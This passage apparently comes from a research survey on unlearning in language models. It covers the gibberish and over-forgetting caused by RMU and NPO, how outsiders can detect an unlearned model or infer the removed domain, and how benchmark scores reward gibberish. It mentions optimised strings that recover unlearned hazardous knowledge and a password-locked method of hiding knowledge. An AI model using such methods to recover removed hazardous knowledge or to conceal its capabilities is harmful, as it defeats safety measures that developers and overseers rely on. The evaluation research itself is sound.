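Over-forgetting is the loss of harmless knowledge or coherence outside the intended forget domain. RMU costs a model only a point or two on MMLU as a whole, but a large loss in two of its 57 subjects hardly affects that average. Li and colleagues therefore reported four subjects separately. Two of them, virology and computer security, are the nearest that MMLU has to the hazardous knowledge they were removing. The other two, college biology and college computer science, lie a step further away. The scores are percent correct before and after RMU:

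| Model | Virology | Computer security | College biology | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 50.0 → 49.0 |
| Yi-34B | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

Guessing gives 25%, so Zephyr-7B lost nearly all its knowledge of virology, and Yi-34B ended slightly below chance. Scores fell by 20 to 38 points in computer security, but by at most 5 in college biology and at most 6 in college computer science.

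Li and colleagues did not intend these losses. They sorted knowledge by level of hazard, and they listed the fact that ransomware is a type of malware among the things a model should keep. The MMLU questions on virology and computer security are mostly at that introductory level. Li and colleagues count the losses as a flaw of RMU and attribute them to their choice of Wikitext as the retain set. Because general encyclopaedia articles were the only examples of what to keep, nothing in the training data marked ordinary virology as harmless.

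They had collected more suitable text, including papers from across biology that avoided both the forget set and a list of hazardous keywords, and computing passages on databases, operating systems and web development. They left both collections out because RMU performed better when the retain set was quite different from the forget set. They suspected that similar text would teach the model some of the unlearned material again. At least with these datasets, developers who use RMU therefore have to choose between removing the target knowledge thoroughly and preserving related knowledge.

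The same thing happened with subjects that have nothing to do with weapons. In a further experiment on Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used textbooks to remove three ordinary subjects from MMLU, one at a time, and each time tracked a closely related subject that the model was supposed to keep:

| Subject removed | Score on it | Related subject to keep | Score on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (international and professional) | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 |
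| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |

Scores fell more on jurisprudence, the theory of law, than on law itself. They fell only about four points on econometrics, although universities class it under economics just as they class jurisprudence under law. The difference may lie in vocabulary, since a question about jurisprudence uses the same words as a law textbook, while one about econometrics uses the language of statistics. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it agrees with the results for single words.

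Peleg and colleagues measured the same fall-off in finer steps. They wrote sixteen tiers of harmless questions, starting with other facts about the shuttle Challenger, such as the year of its first flight, and moving out through similar shuttles and accidents to more distant topics. The original Llama model answered 44% of the closest tier correctly, and after RMU it answered none correctly. Accuracy changed little on the other tiers, going from 36% to 37.6% on the next five and from 47.6% to 44.8% on the ten beyond those.

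### Questions that only the unlearned model fails

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, examined written answers instead of multiple-choice scores. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, and that cannot be answered from the forget set. The last condition excludes questions that the developers meant the model to fail.

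To find gaps in the model's knowledge near the removed subject, they picked five keywords from each of 200 texts in the biology forget set and had a language model write a harmless question about each keyword, for a total of 1,000 questions. A second language model, GPT-4o mini, removed questions that were invalid or that some text in the forget set could help to answer, leaving 105. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10, with 1 typically meaning an incomplete or nonsensical reply.

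The original Zephyr-7B averaged 7.8 on these questions and never received a 1. The RMU version averaged 4.5 and received a 1 on 48 of them (45.7%). On MMLU and MT-Bench, the RMU version again looked almost undamaged.

A score of 1 covers irrelevant answers as well as gibberish, so 45.7% is an upper estimate of how often the answers were gibberish. Words from the forget set make gibberish much more likely but do not guarantee it, since every question here contained or concerned such a word and slightly more than half of the answers still scored above 1.

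Ko and colleagues also searched for holes further from the removed domain. They trained a separate language model to write questions and rewarded it when the RMU model replied to a valid question with gibberish. They also rewarded variety, to keep it from repeating one successful question. Its starting points included questions based on Wikipedia as well as the forget set, so the search could reach any subject. The search produced 1,627 questions with the highest reward, and 75 remained after the same filter and another that removed near-duplicates. The RMU model received a 1 on all but one of them (98.7%).

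That percentage was almost guaranteed to be near 100%, because the questions were included for having made the RMU model fail. It does not measure how often the model fails on harmless questions in general. The search does show that there are harmless questions the model fails and that an automated method can find dozens of them. One asked how virology relates to other sciences, such as medicine and molecular biology, and the RMU model could not write a coherent reply.

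The 75 questions the search found were no more semantically diverse than the 105 written from forget-set keywords, and Ko and colleagues describe the two sets as semantically similar. They suspect that RMU damages mainly the specialised vocabulary of its forget set, so a search for failures keeps returning to similar questions. If RMU had also caused failures in subjects like cooking, history and sport, the search would probably have found some, since it was free to look there.

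They ran the same procedure on three other methods, using a different model and a different forget set (50 harmful answers on subjects such as weapons and drugs). On questions written from keywords, a version of gradient ascent received the lowest grade 75.2% of the time, and a version of NPO 31.7%. Because the model, the forget set and the questions all differed, these figures can't be used to rank RMU against the other methods.

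### Chemistry, and the question of intent

WMDP's chemistry questions cover how to obtain, synthesise and deploy chemical weapons and explosives, including how to evade detection, but RMU was never aimed at them. It barely changed the scores on these questions, and the largest drop, in Yi-34B, was about 13 questions. A model with badly scrambled activations could hardly have kept those scores, so the unlearned models' written answers on chemistry are probably coherent too.

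This is partly due to RMU. When Li and colleagues used three other unlearning methods to remove only biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, the chemistry score fell by 4 to 12 points. Those methods damaged the model more generally, so an observer would have found it harder to tell from its failures which domains had been removed.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, offer some support from a different kind of test. For the first 100 questions from each of the three WMDP subjects, they looked for the shortest string of characters that would make a model answer correctly when added to the question, and counted a success if the string was short enough. When the model had to write out the answer, they name only biology and cybersecurity as subjects where RMU's success rate was below the original model's. When the model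 only had to choose a letter, the original and unlearned models were fairly close, so the test is weak evidence about where the edge lies.

The chemistry scores and the chat about bacteria show that the gibberish follows a question's subject, not how harmful it is. The model keeps its ability to answer a question about deploying a chemical weapon, but produces nonsense when asked about washing off bacteria. The word "dangerous" in the question about virulence also had no visible effect. Łucki and colleagues concluded from their conversations that the RMU model could not tell malicious from benevolent intentions. This is unsurprising because neither training loss refers to intent, and the forget set consists of research papers and technical notes that a vaccine researcher and an attacker might both read.

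The gibberish shows roughly which domain the developers removed. In the RMU models, it clusters in virology, microbiology and computer security, and rarely appears in economics, computer science or chemistry. It is a less reliable guide to the domain's edge. It also appears in response to questions about hygiene and introductory virology, and to unrelated questions that mention certain viruses. In Peleg and colleagues' test, many questions about removed facts produced no gibberish when they didn't name the topic.

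How far the gibberish extends past the edge of the forget domain depends on how that domain is defined. Ko and colleagues discarded nearly 90% of their questions, and they attribute this to overlap between the questions and the large amount of harmless biology in the PubMed papers. If the forget domain is whatever those papers discuss, then it includes ordinary virology, and the gibberish follows its edge fairly well. Li and colleagues wanted to remove only the much smaller body of knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. By that definition, the gibberish affects a good deal of knowledge that should have stayed intact. An outsider who sees only the gibberish can't tell which of the two domains the developers intended to remove.

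### Attempts at a sharper edge

One way to reduce the overshoot is to make the model less sensitive to single words. Dang and colleagues do this with Random Noise Augmentation. The retain loss trains the model to match its old activations on ordinary text, and their technique adds a small amount of random noise to those targets. This is meant to make the model ignore small disturbances in its activations on such text.

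They estimate the probability that the technique cancels the effect of a stray forget-domain word as

$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1+\frac{\lVert g_{\text{per}}\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

where η is the variance of the disturbance that the word causes, ν is the variance of the added noise, and the ratio on the right compares how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in its activations with the word (*g*<sub>per</sub>) and without it (*g*). If the two sensitivities are equal and the noise is as strong as the disturbance, *P* is about 35%. With four times as much noise it is about 42%, and however much noise the developers add, it never passes 50%.

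The formula assumes that a stray word shifts the activations by a small random amount, centred on zero. Dang and colleagues found roughly that pattern when they plotted the shifts along two directions. But the shift at "vir" was large, and it sent every later token in nearly the same direction, so the assumption probably holds only for weak triggers in otherwise ordinary questions.

In their experiments, the noise recovered 34.2% of the accuracy that RMU had lost on MMLU questions altered by a single misplaced word, and 81.7% for Adaptive RMU, with little change in the ordinary MMLU and WMDP scores. It also helped on college biology and computer security. Too much noise made the results worse.

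The alternative is to give the model better examples of what to keep. Ko and colleagues took a model unlearned with LLMU and trained it to answer the harmless questions it had failed. Its answers improved, but the harmful knowledge also came back. A classifier flagged none of the model's replies as harmful before this training, but it flagged 10% after one training method and 90% after another.

They then added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start, three times. The harmful replies did not return, but each new model had new holes. The share of keyword questions with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. On new questions that the search program found for each model, the share stayed between 87% and 95%.

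Peleg and colleagues (July 2026) chose their examples more carefully, planning the edge of the removed domain before any unlearning. Their dataset, SUITE, includes training questions from all four groups of knowledge that the model should keep and will be tested on: harmless facts at graded distances from the topic, questions that reuse its words, questions that copy its grammar, and general knowledge. The training questions about the facts to remove are direct or reversed, and indirect questions appear only in the test. They applied each unlearning method twice to remove the Challenger disaster, once with SUITE and once with a simpler set containing only direct questions about the topic and related harmless questions. They then tested both versions on questions that had not been in the training data.

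| Method | Removed facts still obtainable: simple set | Removed facts still obtainable: SUITE | Harmless questions correct: simple set | Harmless questions correct: SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

The original model answered 51.1% of the harmless questions correctly. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, gained most from the better data. Much of the damage that had made it look crude came from retain data that didn't cover what the model should keep. JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, ended within one percentage point of the original model on harmless questions, and no phrasing in the test brought out a removed fact.

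RMU also kept more harmless knowledge with the better data, which supports Li and colleagues' suspicion that the retain set partly caused its overshoot. Even with the better data, every removed fact could still be obtained through at least one kind of question, which Peleg and colleagues count as a previously unknown limitation of RMU. The result comes from one topic and a model with three billion parameters, and RMU was designed to remove whole fields by training on long documents, not 25 facts by training on short questions.

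SUITE's precision also depends on how small its topics are. Peleg and colleagues could list the facts about one shuttle accident, check them by hand and write harmless questions at sixteen distances from them. No such list exists for virology. Harmless topics close to virology include medicine, farming, food safety and everyday hygiene, and the retain questions would have to cover enough of them that a request for handwashing advice no longer sets off the collapse.

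## How reliably can an outsider find the removed domain from the gibberish?

The researchers who mapped where RMU's gibberish starts and stops knew what was in the forget set, so they knew what to ask. An outsider who can only send prompts has to work out from the replies whether the developers removed anything and, if so, which subject. An unlearning method can make one of these questions easy to answer and the other hard.

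### Telling an unlearned model from the original

In the most detailed measurements, Chen and colleagues put the same questions to four models and to versions of each unlearned with RMU or NPO. They trained a classifier to tell from the text of a single answer whether it came from an unlearned model. The classifier used LLM2Vec, a language model adapted to turn text into a list of numbers, and a small neural network that classified the answer from those numbers.

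The training answers came from 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 MMLU questions. Chen and colleagues tested the classifier on answers to 355 new questions from each set, and to 355 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general chat conversations. Guessing would be right half the time. The results, in percent correct:

| Model | RMU: WMDP | RMU: MMLU | RMU: UltraChat | NPO: WMDP | NPO: MMLU | NPO: UltraChat |
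|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 91 | 54 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 79 | 68 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95 | 77 | 65 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Yi-34B | 94 | 96 | 87 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

After RMU, more than 90% of every model's answers to WMDP questions revealed the unlearning. Zephyr-7B's answers to harmless questions showed almost no sign of it, so someone who chatted with that model only about economics or cooking would have little reason to suspect it had been unlearned.

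For Yi-34B, however, the classifier did as well on MMLU answers as on WMDP answers. Gibberish can't explain this, since RMU did not visibly change the perplexity of the model's MMLU answers. The classifier must have detected something subtler, such as a change in length or wording. For example, the original and RMU versions both answered a question about clustering algorithms correctly, but the RMU version gave a shorter analysis with different wording.

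Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models leave stronger traces. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from only four models, each from a different family and with its own RMU settings. Qwen2.5-14B was also no easier to detect on harmless prompts than Llama-3.1-8B, which is little more than half its size.

NPO is easy to detect with any kind of prompt because it degrades answers everywhere. When asked why certain respiratory viruses keep circulating despite strict controls, the RMU version of Yi-34B wrote "around and and about and tips", and the NPO version produced a string of reserved placeholder symbols that never occur in ordinary text. When asked what structural interventions in public health usually target, the RMU version answered fluently and sensibly, but the NPO version produced placeholder symbols again.

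*Seamless Deception* (2026) objects that such results may show only that unlearning has wrecked the model's fluency. It studies a different kind of concealment, in which a model hides what it knows unless the prompt contains a password. One form of this left the model's fluency and task performance intact, and classifiers could still identify the model. The objection fits NPO well but fits the RMU version of Yi-34B poorly, since that model lost less than two points on MMLU and the classifier recognised 96% of its MMLU answers. Gibberish therefore matters more for finding out what changed in a model than for detecting that it changed, which people can do without it.

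### Finding which subject changed

Chen and colleagues' classifier doesn't name a subject. But they also trained versions of it on answers to only one set of questions, and these show whether the damage looks the same everywhere. If a classifier trained on WMDP answers also works on MMLU answers, then the model's answers on both must have changed in a similar way. The table gives percent correct for the smallest and largest models:

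| Trained on | Tested on | Zephyr-7B, RMU | Zephyr-7B, NPO | Yi-34B, RMU | Yi-34B, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | WMDP | 97 | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| WMDP | MMLU | 52 | 100 | 61 | 100 |
| MMLU | WMDP | 50 | 100 | 69 | 100 |
| MMLU | MMLU | 53 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

With NPO, it makes no difference which answers the classifier is trained on, because the damage is the same on every subject and so doesn't show which domain was removed. With RMU on Zephyr-7B, a classifier that recognises the broken WMDP answers finds nothing like them on MMLU. With RMU on Yi-34B, a classifier trained on the gibberish about hazardous subjects is poor at detecting the slight change of style elsewhere, and vice versa, which suggests that these are two separate effects.

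An outsider can therefore tell more easily from NPO's text that someone altered the model, but can find the removed domain more easily from RMU's. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, found a similar contrast when they compared eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. One of their tests imitates an attacker who checks whether a model's answers about the removed authors look abnormal next to its other answers. RMU failed this test because its answers about the removed authors stood out. NPO passed, but its performance on the authors it should have kept collapsed, and answers about removed authors can't stand out when the rest are poor too.

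RMU also did badly on the authors it should have kept, so its advantage in revealing the removed domain may shrink when the forget and retain sets are as similar as two groups of invented authors. Methods other than RMU can also produce nonsense mainly in the removed domain. In *BLADE*, the model wrote nonsense on some of the questions it was meant to forget, while its answers on retained subjects remained fully coherent.

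The 91% for Zephyr-7B is the accuracy of a classifier trained on thousands of labelled answers from the unlearned model and its original, half of them about the removed subject. Anyone with that training data already knows what the developers removed, so the figure is not the chance that an outsider would find it. The figure also combines two kinds of error, broken answers that the classifier missed and sound answers that it flagged. In one respect it may understate what a person could do, since nobody needs training to notice that a paragraph has turned into a run of the letter g, as one of Zephyr-7B's did.

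### Deciding whether a prompt belongs to the removed domain

Chen and colleagues also tried a task closer to the outsider's problem. Once someone has established that a model is unlearned, can they tell whether a particular prompt falls inside the forget domain? For this they used the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token, not the text. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of token *i*, the entropy is

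$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

It is zero when the model is certain of one token, and grows as the probability spreads over more of them. They also recorded the probability of the most likely token, the total probability of the few most likely tokens, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities (*p*) are from the original model's (*q*):

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

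This is zero if the two models agree exactly.

On WMDP prompts, RMU raised Zephyr-7B's average entropy from 1.96 to 3.88, while NPO lowered it to 0.001, meaning the NPO model produced its gibberish with almost no uncertainty. On MMLU prompts, RMU barely changed the entropy (3.37 to 3.48), but NPO lowered it to 0.46. The RMU figures are more useful to someone looking for the removed subject, because RMU changed entropy substantially only on the WMDP prompts.

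Chen and colleagues used the NPO version of Zephyr-7B to build two reference profiles from these statistics, one for forget-domain prompts and one for other prompts. They then gave new prompts to all the unlearned models and classified each prompt by comparing it with the profiles. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, they classified more than 70% correctly, and accuracy was consistently highest on the NPO models. This is expected, because an NPO profile has almost no entropy on forget-domain prompts, so it doesn't fit RMU models well, whose entropy rises on those prompts.

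Some of the published statistics are odd. Qwen2.5-14B has identical figures before and after NPO, although NPO changed its test scores. The original models also have divergences well above zero, although a model's divergence from itself should be zero. The 70% is therefore best treated as a rough indication.

The observer also needs prompts known to lie in the forget domain to build the profiles, and token probabilities and the original model to compute the statistics. Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities. The profiles did carry over from Zephyr-7B to other models, but all of those models had unlearned the same WMDP subjects. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a profile built on biology and cybersecurity would detect the removal of a novelist's books, for example.

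### Picking one forgotten question from a list

Mou, Deepak and colleagues tested a much smaller removal than two whole fields of knowledge in *FUMA*, a 2025 Stanford student project. They used GradDiff, a version of gradient ascent, to make Llama-2-7B forget one question and its answer, and repeated this with different questions and settings to produce 258 unlearned models. The questions came from TOFU and from RWKU, a set of questions about 200 real celebrities.

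An attacker receives one unlearned model and a list of five questions, and has to say which one it was trained to forget. In the easy version, the other four questions can be about anybody. In the hard version they are about the same person. Mou and colleagues compared attackers with different kinds of access:

| What the attacker uses | Right answer, easy version | Right answer, hard version |
|---|---|---|
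| Guessing | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 reading the five answers | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| How surprising the model finds each question | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| The weights: size of the gradient | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| The weights: gradient in the added weights, relative to the rest | 99% | 99% |

GPT-4 read the answers of 71 models and picked the right question for 16 of them (22.5%), compared with about 14 expected from guessing. In the hard version, the right question was among its first two choices 52% of the time, compared with 40% for guessing, which may be a faint sign that the text contained some clue.

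The gradient shows how strongly each weight would change if someone trained the model on a given question. Mou and colleagues stored all the changes from unlearning in a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter. The forgotten question produced an unusually large gradient in the adapter compared with the rest of the model. An attack based on this comparison found the question 98% of the time from a list of 1,000. Given no list, it searched all 2,878 questions in RWKU and succeeded with 27 of 30 models. But if the developers merged the adapter into the main weights before publishing the model, an attacker could not make the comparison.

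The poor result for text is weak evidence about gibberish, because the models produced hardly any. Mou and colleagues chose a length of training at which the answers were starting to change but still read well. In one of their examples, the model had to forget that a fictitious author was born in Brussels. At that length of training it still answered Brussels, and it switched to Montreal only later. With a model like that, GPT-4 had to pick out the damaged answer from five that were all sound.

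Mou and colleagues also tested only one model, used one unlearning method for their main results, and had a tiny forget set. Their attacks based on surprise became more accurate when they removed up to 20 questions about the same person, so removing a whole subject would presumably be easier to spot. They did show that after careful, narrow unlearning, a capable reader may be unable to tell the model's text from normal, even though the target can still be identified almost perfectly from the weights.

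### What one broken answer is worth

Even obvious gibberish is weaker evidence of a removed topic than it seems, because most topics are intact. Suppose, using invented figures, that the developers removed 1 topic in 100, and that a question produces gibberish 91% of the time on a removed topic and 9% of the time on an intact one. If an outsider asked one question about each topic, only about 9% of the gibberish answers would be about removed topics.

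If an outsider asks about 10,000 topics, 100 of which have been removed, 91 of the removed topics and 891 of the 9,900 intact ones produce gibberish. Only 91 of the 982 topics that produce gibberish, or about 9%, have been removed.

More questions on the same topic help. If the errors are independent, each further broken answer multiplies the odds by 0.91/0.09, which is about 10. After *k* broken answers in a row, the odds that the developers removed the topic are

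$$\frac{1}{99}\times\left(\frac{0.91}{0.09}\right)^{k}$$

That gives a probability of 9% after one answer, 51% after two and 91% after three. By this estimate, an outsider could cover a hundred topics with a few hundred questions and get a short, fairly reliable list.

The errors are probably not independent. Over-forgetting damages certain harmless topics close to the removed one, so questions on those topics fail repeatedly. A word that triggers the gibberish is likely to appear in every question on its topic, and a faulty software setting persists from one question to the next.

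To see how much this matters, keep the overall false-alarm rate at 9% but suppose that 5% of intact topics always produce gibberish, and that the rest do so about 4% of the time, by chance. Repeated questions soon rule out the chance failures, but they can never rule out the permanent ones:

| Broken answers in a row | Probability of removal, independent errors | Probability of removal, 5% of intact topics always fail |
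|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 14% |
| 3 | 91% | 13% |

The last figure dips slightly because a removed topic occasionally produces a good answer, whereas the permanently damaged ones never do.

One of Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that the classifier's errors cluster. They had Llama-3.1-8B and its RMU version answer each question several times, with some randomness, and counted the classifier as correct if it judged at least one of the answers correctly. On WMDP questions, its accuracy was 93.2% with one answer, 96.7% with three and 97.9% with five. If errors were independent, the classifier would misjudge all three answers about 0.03% of the time and all five almost never. The actual rates were about 3% and 2%. Answers to different questions on a topic should have less in common than repeated answers to the same question, so the real situation probably lies between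 the two columns of the table.

Gibberish is much better for confirming a suspicion about which topic was removed than for finding the topic without one, because the starting probability matters as much as the test's error rates. Suppose a test is right 70% of the time for both kinds of prompt, as Chen and colleagues' second task roughly was. If 1 topic in 100 has been removed, one positive result would raise the probability that the tested topic is the removed one to only about 2%. But an outsider rarely begins with no idea, since developers are known to worry about biology and cybersecurity. If someone thought there was a 1 in 5 chance that a particular model had lost virology, one broken answer would raise that to 72% at the invented rates above.

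### Other causes of gibberish

Several ordinary faults can make a model write nonsense, and an outsider has to rule them out first.

Small models are prone to gibberish. Even without unlearning, they can fall into repetitive loops on technical subjects, and unlearning easily breaks them altogether. Mou and colleagues first tried Phi-1.5, which is smaller than Llama-2-7B. After unlearning, it did well on TOFU's own measures, but its answers were nonsense, and they gave up on it.

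Formatting errors are another common cause of gibberish. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's, and a model may ramble or print stray symbols if a prompt's markers are missing or misplaced. The placeholder symbols from the NPO version of Yi-34B look just like this kind of fault. Formatting errors and unlearning are likely to be even harder to tell apart in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *GUARD* (2026) tested unlearning methods on one such model with eight billion parameters. Methods that redirect its activations, as RMU does, led to repetition, empty reasoning, and broken markers between the reasoning and the answer, and a user who saw only an empty reasoning section would probably assume the software was at fault.

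Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, can garble the output if taken too far. It can also hide what a model has lost. Mou and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantizing an unlearned model restored some of the removed knowledge, so a compressed copy might answer questions that the full model can't.

Most of these faults affect every subject, so asking about a few unrelated ones will usually expose them. Causes that affect only some subjects are harder to rule out. A weak model may answer questions about cooking but fail on molecular biology because it never learned much molecular biology. Safety training can also look like unlearning. Representation rerouting produces gibberish on many kinds of harmful requests, so failures on weapons, drugs and malware would look like three missing subjects.

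The best control is the original model. If it answers a question well with the same settings, and the suspect model answers with nonsense, then weakness, formatting and quantization are no longer plausible explanations. In Mou and colleagues' results, the attacker's success rate in the easy version rose from 20% to 49% when the attacker measured how much more surprising each question had become to the model since unlearning, instead of how surprising it was. Customers of a commercial service can seldom make this comparison, because the company doesn't offer the original model and may never have released it.

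### Searching for a subject that nobody has disclosed

None of these experiments required anyone to identify the removed domain without hints. Chen and colleagues trained their classifiers on WMDP answers, and FUMA's attackers chose from a set of questions that included the right one. Ko and colleagues came closer with a search program rewarded for finding gibberish. It could move to any topic, but its starting points included questions written from the forget set.

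*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a blind search. It describes a program that questions an unlearned model and concentrates on the names that provoke the most suspicious replies. The program sees only the text of the replies and has no access to the forget set or the original model. Au and colleagues tested it on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, three unlearning methods and three sets of mostly invented facts. Whenever the developers had removed a single target, the program identified it correctly.

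With two targets, it always ranked the right names at the top, but in 10 of 36 runs it misjudged how many there were. On the dataset about relations between pairs of names, a simpler program that tried every possible question still picked the wrong pair 11% of the time, because neighbouring facts were damaged too and the model also reacted oddly to related pairs. An outsider who tries to separate bioweapons from ordinary virology by reading gibberish faces the same difficulty on a larger scale.

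Au and colleagues' program looks for refusals rather than gibberish. The unlearning methods they tested tend to leave a model that says it doesn't know or can't help, so even a fluent reply can reveal what was removed. Gibberish might be a better signal, since a working model refuses many questions for ordinary reasons but seldom writes nonsense, though they did not test this. Their program took its names from questions the model was supposed to keep answering, because they assumed the removed person or company would appear there too. An outsider might not have such a list, and no such list covers every subject a developer might remove.

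No published study appears to have given human testers a model with an undisclosed subject removed and asked them to name the subject from the model's answers. A fair test would include intact models and models damaged in other ways, so that testers could be wrong about whether a subject was missing. It would also need to score near misses, such as answering "microbiology" when the developers had targeted bioweapons. Until someone runs such a test, the case that an outsider can identify a removed domain from gibberish rests on classifiers that were given the domain in advance and on a search for refusals rather than gibberish.

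## Why do common unlearning scores overlook or reward gibberish?

Researchers who publish unlearning methods mostly judge their models by scores, whereas outsiders have to judge a model by what it writes. Forgetting scores use questions from the forget domain and count any failure to give the removed answer as a success. Retention scores use questions from outside that domain, so a model that writes gibberish only on the forget domain can do well on both.

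### Choosing among four letters

A WMDP prompt contains a question, four options and the word "Answer:". Zephyr-7B computes a probability for each of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, but Li and colleagues compared only the letters A to D. Suppose an unlearned model gives "The" a probability of 90%, A 0.04%, and B, C and D less. The test records A as its answer, although the model would probably have written "The", perhaps followed by nothing sensible. If its ranking of the letters is unrelated to the right answers, it will score about 25% over many questions, the same as a fluent model with no knowledge of biology.

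Li and colleagues tested fluency with MT-Bench, a general conversation test, but they listed it among the checks on what a model should keep. It exposed the collapse of the model unlearned with LLMU, but it can't expose damage limited to virology. RMU lowered the scores of the three models by no more than 0.23 points, a small drop, yet the RMU version of Zephyr-7B began a list of advice about bacteria and ended up writing "(fixed)".

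Feng and colleagues searched for short strings that make a model answer WMDP questions correctly, and compared three ways of counting an answer as correct: the right letter ranked above the other three letters, it ranked above every other token in the vocabulary, or the model wrote out the text of the right option. They tested the original Zephyr-7B and versions unlearned with RMU and NPO.

When the test compared only the four answer letters, both unlearned models had slightly lower success rates than the original. When the right letter had to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, both did much worse. When the models had to write the answer, RMU still lowered the success rate on the two subjects it had removed, but NPO tended to raise it. The same NPO model therefore looks slightly unlearned, thoroughly unlearned or not unlearned at all, depending on the scoring method.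 The drop in the vocabulary-wide test probably means that the unlearned models still ranked the letters sensibly but were no longer likely to write a letter, a change that a test comparing only the letters can't detect.

Scoring by answer letter can also overstate how much usable knowledge an attacker has recovered. Feng and colleagues put an optimised string before the biology questions to bring back an unlearned model's knowledge. Accuracy rose to 53.9% when scored by letter, close to the original model's, but was only 26.3% when they checked the text the model wrote. Letter scores therefore don't show whether an attacker would get a usable answer or an ordinary user would get a readable one. Feng and colleagues recommend testing a model in the ways people will use it, including open-ended writing, and reporting the results for each format.

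### Counting shared words

Tests of written answers often use ROUGE-L, which compares the model's answer with a reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. In its recall form, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{number of words in the longest shared series}}{\text{number of words in the reference}}$$

A score of 1 means the model reproduced the whole reference answer, and 0 means its answer shares no words with the reference. Researchers want a low score on the forget set, and any text without the reference's words gets one.

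*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.2-1B forget a tenth of the fictitious authors in TOFU, which produced the model that repeats "always". When asked about the professions of one author's parents, a mechanic and a florist, the model wrote "always" hundreds of times. It scored 0.00 on ROUGE-L, on the probability it gave to the correct answer, and on truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers. Lower means better forgetting on all three measures, so the model got a perfect result.

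The same scores can also make a leak look like forgetting. After unlearning with NPO, the model was asked what language another author writes in and answered, "She mainly writes in English." This is the correct fact that the model was supposed to lose. But the reference answer is a longer sentence that also mentions the author's name and her global audience, so ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 before unlearning to 0.20, and the probability of the reference fell from 0.98 to 0.06. The useless "always" scores better than this helpful sentence, which is the right order for measuring forgetting, but both answers look like progress.

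Gradient ascent would fail a full evaluation because the model also wrote "always" when asked about knowledge it should have kept. When the damage stays inside the forget domain, the scores reward gibberish without this penalty.

*Position (2026)*, which argues that researchers apply the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, traces the problem to how evaluations define success. Most treat a model as having forgotten if it no longer reproduces the correct answer, and do not compare it with a model retrained without the forget set. This favours methods that simply block answers, because they optimise what the benchmark measures.

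Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one helps only if the score penalizes overshooting. One common approach measures how far a score has moved from the original model's value towards the retrained model's. Suppose ROUGE-L on the forget set is 1.0 for the original model and 0.4 for the retrained one, which still guesses some words correctly because it writes normal sentences. A model that writes "always" scores 0, so it has moved 1.0 when the target was only 0.6 away, or 167% of the way. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) caps progress at 100%, which would give the gibberish full marks on that measure.

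### How OpenUnlearning scores fluency

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) introduces a shared benchmark that includes a fluency score for the forget set. A publicly available classifier estimates how likely each of the model's answers to questions about the removed subject is to be gibberish. The benchmark groups this score under utility, with the tests of what the model has kept, rather than under forgetting.

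One evaluation combines scores with the harmonic mean, which for two scores *a* and *b* is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*) and stays low if either is low. Utility is the harmonic mean of fluency on the forget set and a score for kept knowledge, both measured relative to the original model. Forgetting is the harmonic mean of four measures of how poorly the model predicts or completes the removed answers. A third score, for privacy, measures how closely the model's behaviour on the forget set matches that of a model retrained without that set.

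Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU. These are the results for three of them and for the retrained model. The last two columns are harmonic means of the three scores and of forgetting and utility alone:

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
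| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
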